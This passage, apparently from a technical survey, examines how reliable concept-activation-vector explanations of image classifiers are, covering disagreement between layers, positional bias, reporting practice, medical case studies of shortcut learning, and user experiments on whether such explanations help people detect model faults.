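Many layers replace negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 3 before this step raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves the result at 0. A fixed step in one layer therefore produces different steps in the next layer for different images. Nicolson et al. prove that two CAVs in different layers can have the same effect on every image only if the computation between those layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the first CAV. They consider this very unlikely in a real network.

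A direct search in one layer of a ResNet-50 found no vector that exactly matched the "striped" CAV from an earlier layer. The ordinary "striped" CAV from the later layer matched less closely than the best vector from the search, but more closely than random vectors.

TCAV scores can conflict between layers of the same model. On Elements, a linear classifier could recognise crosses with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but "cross" seemed to raise the score for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at the next. In the ResNet-50, stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards near the end of the network but not earlier, although all the layers encoded stripes.

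To find out how common this is, Nicolson et al. counted the layers where a concept scored higher than random vectors do on average. Their consistency measure is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect, 0.5 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For the ResNet-50, it averaged 0.87 over 6 classes and 16 concepts. The layers split evenly in 2% of the results, and 14% of the results were at 0.5 or below. Someone who tests a single layer will therefore usually get the majority answer, but can't tell from that layer alone whether they did.

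Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues similarly found that moving towards "dog" tended to raise the scores of dog breeds at most layers of their ResNet-50, but had no clear effect at several late layers. They attribute this to the CAVs at those layers, since concepts generally get easier to read in later layers. They recommend choosing a layer by how well its CAV represents the concept, not just by accuracy.

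### Agreement by construction

*GCAV* proposes replacing the separate CAVs with one vector for the whole network. A small network for each layer compresses that layer's CAV to a standard length. Further training brings the compressed vectors for the same concept closer together, and another network combines them into a single vector. The method then expands this vector to each layer's size and computes a TCAV score there.

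For dots and zebras in GoogleNet, the standard deviation of the TCAV scores across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019. But the combining network's training directly penalises this variation, and gives the penalty three times the weight of staying close to the original CAVs. Low variation shows that the training worked, but it isn't evidence that the scores are right, because a method that gave every concept 0.6 at every layer would have no variation.

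A better test is whether the scores distinguish relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. For zebras, stripes should matter more than zigzags:

| Network | Stripes, TCAV | Zigzags, TCAV | Stripes, GCAV | Zigzags, GCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

These are averages over layers. The gap widened in GoogleNet, but in the other two networks zigzags still scored at least as high as stripes. A zigzag resembles a zebra's stripes, so the networks may really respond to both. Without a known answer, we can't tell whether the new scores are more accurate or only more uniform.

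Disagreement between layers can also be informative. For example, a network may encode an artifact in its early layers and discard it before the output, which a single score for all layers would hide. Agreement between methods is better evidence when they could have given different results, as with separate CAVs at several layers and a test that edits the image.

### Where the concept is in the frame

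Because an ordinary CAV has separate weights for each position, it can represent stripes on the left if most of the concept images show them there. Nicolson et al. detect this by plotting the length of the CAV's weight vector at each position as a grid. Positions with values near zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score.

They also trained a network on Elements to recognise "striped triangles on the left". CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while CAVs for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors. A user who accidentally creates a position-dependent CAV could therefore wrongly conclude that a concept doesn't matter.

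The bias isn't always obvious from the images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that CAVs for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. CAVs with the same weights at every position were much less prone to this and gave scores closer to 0.5 for unrelated classes.

Sharing the weights has a drawback when position is part of the concept, as with the dark borders around some medical photographs. Flipping the concept images at random is a milder remedy. When Nicolson et al. did this for dark borders, accuracy improved, but the CAV still gave more weight to the top of the image than to the other sides, possibly because the model itself encodes the borders unevenly.

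### What to report with a result

Suppose a developer wants to report that a network relies on people to recognise tench. Besides the score, a reader would need:

- The source and number of the concept images and negative images, and the reason for choosing those negatives. If half of the "person" pictures show people outdoors, the negatives should include outdoor scenes too.
- The spread of the score over repeated draws of random images, and over different halves of the folder of concept images. Averaging covers only the first of these.
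- The result with a second probe dataset, or at least an estimate of how closely the first one resembles the training data.
- The CAV's accuracy on new images, with separate figures for hard cases such as empty fishing boats and people indoors. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also recommend checking how well the CAV's map overlaps with outlines of the concept and whether the CAV still works after changes to the image.
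- The similarity between the "person" CAV and the CAVs for likely companions, such as "hand", "water" and "fishing rod", along with how often each pair appears together. If two concepts never appear apart, the result applies to the pair.
- The scores for several layers chosen in advance, including those that disagree, and a plot of the CAV's weights by position.
- The effect of editing the person in a sample of photographs while leaving the fish alone. If the score is high but the edits barely change the tench probability, the report should give both results and shouldn't claim that the network relies on people.

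## Case studies in medicine and experiments with users

Concept explanations need separate tests for correctness and usefulness, the first on the model and the second on people. An explanation can correctly identify what a model uses without helping the reader, or it can help people with a task for reasons that have little to do with how the model works.

### Signs of eye disease

Kim and colleagues included a medical example in their 2018 conference paper on TCAV. Their network used photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). They computed TCAV scores for signs that doctors look for, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment.

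For grade 4, the relevant signs had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For grade 1, aneurysms had a fairly high score, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. The network also tended to give grade 1 photographs a grade of 2, which fits this result. A doctor who saw the scores said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

This shows that a specialist could read the scores and suggest a correction. But Kim and colleagues didn't retrain the network or edit the aneurysms in the photographs, so the overgrading may have had another cause.

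### Binge drinking and brain scans

Rane and colleagues ran follow-up tests when they applied ICON, their method for dividing a layer's variance among concepts, to two models of brain scans. Earlier research had predicted alcohol misuse from the brain scans of European adolescents. The team wanted to know whether older people's brains show a similar sign of alcohol misuse, so they used scans from UK Biobank, a large health study of middle-aged and older volunteers.

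They compared people who reported binge drinking at least weekly with people who reported never doing so. The two groups, about 6,000 people in total, had similar ages, but sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23. A network trained on their brain scans was 60.0% accurate on about 1,200 other people, where guessing would give 50%. Without further analysis, this could look like modest evidence that binge drinking affects the brain.

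ICON received 30 concepts, including health, income, cognitive tests and scanner settings, plus the outcome (binge drinking). The share of variance explained by sex grew from the early layers to the output, where it was larger than any other concept's. Once ICON had accounted for sex, the outcome explained almost no additional variance. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to the outcome, body mass index and past addiction as well, so it did not settle whether the network had learned a real sign of drinking.

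To check, Rane and colleagues trained a new network with the same settings on a similar sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so two thirds of the original advantage over guessing had disappeared. In ICON's analysis, sex also dominated in a second architecture trained on the original sample, which suggests that the shortcut came from the data.

The original accuracy fits this explanation. With two groups of equal size and a correlation of 0.23, someone who knew only each person's sex could be right up to 61.5% of the time, and the network did no better with a full brain scan.

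The check has two weaknesses. First, it tested a new network, so it shows how little the scans revealed about drinking apart from sex, but gives only indirect evidence of what the original network used. Running the original network on the sex-balanced group would have been more direct. Second, the 53.3% result may be better than chance, because the standard error for 1,200 people is about 1.4 points. The new network may have used a weak sign of drinking or another shortcut.

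### Brain age

The second model predicted people's ages from their scans. Researchers subtract a person's real age from the predicted one to get the "brain-age gap", which they hope will reveal accelerated ageing caused by disease. The gap would be misleading if the model relied on something like scanner settings or income.

Rane and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 people without a neurological or psychiatric diagnosis. On 5,000 others, its age predictions were off by an average of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the predictions to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts combined. The linear probe gave high scores to several of these other concepts, the highest to employment status.

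They took the five highest-ranked concepts from each method, apart from age, which gave eight in total, and ran two tests:

- **Breaking the correlation.** They selected two groups with the same age distribution. In one, the concept kept its usual correlation with age, and in the other it had almost none. If the network used the concept as a stand-in for age, its error should be larger in the second group.
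- **Conditional dependence.** Among 3,738 people, they tested whether the prediction still varied with the concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts.

They repeated both tests for five trained versions of the network. The table shows the average change in error from the first test and the largest of the five P values from the second. A concept counted as significant in the second test if that value was below 0.00625.

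| Concept | Rank in ICON | Rank in probe | Change in error (years) | Largest P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 1 | – | Not testable | Below 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 2 | 3 | +0.010 | Below 0.001 |
| Alcohol use | 3 | – | −0.031 | Below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 4 | – | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 5 | 5 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | – | 4 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
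| Sex | – | 2 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | – | 1 | Not testable | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was significant, and the largest was less than a month. In the second test, the three significant concepts were the three that ICON had ranked highest after age. This is good evidence for ICON, but blood pressure only narrowly missed the threshold, so the match is less exact than it looks. The first test also couldn't cover employment status, the probe's top concept, because some categories were empty in some age groups, such as retired people among the youngest.

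ICON found that the model had no large shortcut, but this is weaker evidence about the brain-age gap than about the predictions. The gap is the predicted age minus the actual age, so much of it must lie in the 22% of the variance that ICON couldn't assign to any concept. The tests gave no evidence that income or scanner settings distort the gap much. It is still unknown whether the gap reflects disease, noise or a concept missing from the list.

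Rane and colleagues chose both cases themselves, as Zhao and colleagues did with their fish and road scenes. Such cases can show that a method gives a specific answer on real data and that the answer passed a test it could have failed. But readers don't know how the cases were chosen or whether others turned out worse, so they can't tell how often the method is right. To measure that, someone would have to choose a set of models in advance and report every result.

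### Faults that nobody suspects

Sex was an obvious concept to include in a study of drinking, but a shortcut can be much harder to guess, and a person can't train a CAV for a concept they haven't thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would still reveal that a model relies on such a shortcut.

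The researchers trained models on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class as a cue. In the hand X-rays, which the model used to estimate the stage of bone development, a hospital tag marked children before puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model faulty if this switched more than 85% of its answers to the marked class, and normal if every cue they tried switched fewer than 10%.

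When the list of concepts included the cue, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but detected the blur less reliably. When the list contained only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of the faulty and normal models didn't differ significantly. With so few concepts, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but the scores would not have alerted a user to the tag. TCAV raised few false alarms, whereas heat maps often highlighted the tag in models that ignored it.

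Extracting concepts automatically didn't solve the problem. Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of an existing method that cuts images into regions and treats groups of regions as concepts. This step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. Only some participants were told about possible false cues. The table shows the median ratings.

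| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who weren't told about possible cues, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, so they were less confident in it but didn't reject it. Only people who knew about possible cues and saw TCAV results rated it below the middle of the scale. TCAV therefore helped people confirm a suspicion, which is useful but much easier than discovering the fault.

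*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation on this task. But a person may not notice the necessary information even if an explanation contains it.

### Correcting a shortcut in tissue images

Delzer and Bender studied what happens after someone has found a shortcut. One of their tasks was to detect breast cancer metastases in microscope images from two hospitals. Images from one hospital were pinker and those from the other more purple. In the strongly biased version of the data, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous images from the other. In the milder version, half of the healthy images came from each hospital.

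Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images. The network trained on the strongly biased version was 99% accurate on the validation images, which had the same bias, but only 55% accurate on 6,800 test images with equal numbers of healthy and cancerous samples from each hospital. A developer with only the original data would not have seen this drop in accuracy.

They compared five ways to correct the networks. Two use a CAV that represents the difference between the hospitals. P-ClArC removes differences between images along the CAV, and RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to the CAV. DFR retrains the last layer on a small balanced set. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which the network does worst. CFKD generates altered images that change the network's prediction. A teacher identifies the ones whose true class hasn't changed,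 and the network trains on those.

The table gives average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut. It includes a second medical task, judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, where the shortcut, the follicle's size, occurred naturally in the data.

| Method | Tissue, strong bias | Tissue, milder bias | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| DFR | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
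| Group DRO | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

The balanced test images are an independent check, and they show that a concept direction can help repair a model trained on the strongly biased tissue images. But the same method, RR-ClArC, did not help on the milder version. Delzer and Bender trained one network per version, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The follicle results are especially uncertain because the rarest combination probably had only about a dozen test images.

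CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the study's nine dataset versions. Bender helped develop CFKD, so the comparison isn't fully independent. CFKD's teacher was a model trained on unbiased data, standing in for a human expert.

The other four methods need to know which images contain the shortcut, and the results above use the true labels. To get labels without using the true ones, Delzer and Bender grouped the network's heat maps by similarity and looked for groups that revealed a shortcut. This didn't produce usable labels for four of the nine versions, including the strongly biased tissue images. Some of the successes took so much tuning that Delzer and Bender doubt someone who didn't already know the shortcut could repeat them. With the automatic labels, RR-ClArC's average accuracy on the follicles was 68.8%, lower than the uncorrected network's.

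Choosing the settings for each method was also hard, because the validation images for each tissue version had only two examples of each rare combination. Finding the fault and collecting enough exceptions to it may therefore be harder than correcting it.

### Predicting what a model will do

Schrouff and colleagues tested whether ICS, their measure of a concept's contribution to one prediction, helps people predict a model's output. They recruited 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. Each saw 40 hand-picked images, many of them unusual, and guessed whether an ImageNet network would label each one "zebra". All participants received basic facts about the network. One group also saw class-level scores for six concepts, such as stripes and horse shape, and another saw those scores plus ICS values for each image.

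An image counted as unclear if fewer than 80% of participants agreed on whether it showed a zebra. The other images were divided by whether the network agreed with the participants.

| Images | No explanation (27 people) | Class-level scores (28 people) | Class-level scores and ICS (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 69% | 65% | 82% |
| Network right (19) | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| Unclear (10) | 65% | 58% | 72% |
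| Network wrong (11) | 68% | 68% | 74% |

Class-level scores didn't help and may have done slight harm. This isn't surprising, since a score for the whole class can't distinguish one image from another. Adding ICS raised accuracy by 13 points compared with no explanation, but the gain wasn't statistically significant on the 11 images that the network got wrong. Developers most need explanations for such images, but 11 are too few to rule out a real benefit.

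The larger problem is that ICS values can reveal the network's output. If the network assigns an image almost no zebra probability, there is little for ICS to attribute, and every concept will usually have a value near zero. This happened with a picture of a cross between a donkey and a zebra, which the network didn't label "zebra". Some participants wondered whether zeros meant "not zebra". People may therefore have predicted the output without learning how the network used stripes. The same objection applies to De Santis and colleagues' test with GPT-5.

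A better test would be to show people explanations for some images and then ask them to predict the network's output for new images without explanations. If they predicted better than a group that had seen only the network's answers, they would have learned something about the network from the explanations.

### How many concepts people can follow

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people, most with little knowledge of machine learning, to work through explanations of a scene classifier. Each person saw ten photographs. Three groups marked which concepts were present in each photograph, using lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. The explanation gave every concept a weight for each of four scenes, so the marks produced a score for each scene. A fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

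| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, a prediction was correct if the scene with the highest score matched the classifier's output. The researchers had chosen photographs for which marking every concept correctly would always give the right scene. Participants' mistakes in recognising concepts therefore lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points, even with only eight concepts. Even a perfectly accurate explanation can fail if people don't recognise concepts such as "pedestal" or "screen door" in the photograph.

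The concept groups were slightly more accurate than the group with examples, but individual results varied widely. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 5-point advantage of the group with eight concepts has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that concepts beat a few example images, which took less time.

Participants also saw how accuracy improves with longer explanations, then chose how many concepts they wanted. Of the five options, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, but this number comes mainly from participants' preferences. Recognition had already fallen by 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts, so a shorter list would be safer when a person has to check each concept.

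### A simple grid of images

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) made a more demanding comparison in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, built from blocks, that differ in leg position. In the training data, the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks also correlated with the class. They changed one attribute at a time and measured the effect on the network's output, so they knew which attributes it used.

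The researchers randomly assigned 240 people to one of three explanations of a neural network. The first was a simple grid of 50 images sorted by the network's score. The second showed counterfactuals, pictures that gradually changed until the network's answer changed. The third showed concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network, with the relevant regions highlighted. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The researchers registered their hypotheses and tests in advance, and analysed 192 people after excluding those who seriously misunderstood the task or copied their answers.

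| Attribute | Used by the network | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background colour | No | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | – | 81% | 85% | 32% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the extracted concepts misled people. About four in five participants in that group thought the background was relevant. Many expected the program to highlight a relevant feature consistently and separately from other features, but colour, shape and legs all occupy the same part of the picture. The counterfactuals helped people detect the colour bias, but slight background changes misled some of them. The overall advantage of the counterfactuals over the grid wasn't significant.

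This result doesn't carry over directly to user-defined concepts, because the extracted concepts had no names and correlated only weakly with the network's output. The score of a CAV trained for "animal colour" would have directly addressed one of the five questions. But Sixt and colleagues show that a simple alternative can be strong. A developer who suspects that colour matters can sort images by the model's score and look for colour differences before collecting any concept examples.

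### What people like and what they can do

Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which people preferred concept explanations to heat maps and example images because they resemble human reasoning. In their own experiment, though, concepts had no clear advantage over examples. Kim and colleagues found in their experiment with heat maps that people's confidence is no better than their preferences as a guide to how well an explanation works.

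Ratings of a model are also hard to interpret. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some participants in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues may therefore have noticed the cue but recommended the dog-breed model anyway, perhaps because they thought the fault didn't matter much. Others may have given it a low rating for an unrelated reason. Asking participants to name the cue would have measured detection more directly.

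None of these experiments tested whether developers could choose concepts for a real model and find its faults, the task for which they would most want user-defined concepts. A trial could give developers models with and without planted shortcuts and the same amount of time for each. Some would use a concept tool, and others would sort and inspect images. The researchers would count the shortcuts each group named correctly and its false alarms, and measure how much the developers' corrections improved accuracy on images without the shortcut. The time limit should include collecting concept examples, because developers who only inspect images could use that time to look at many more.
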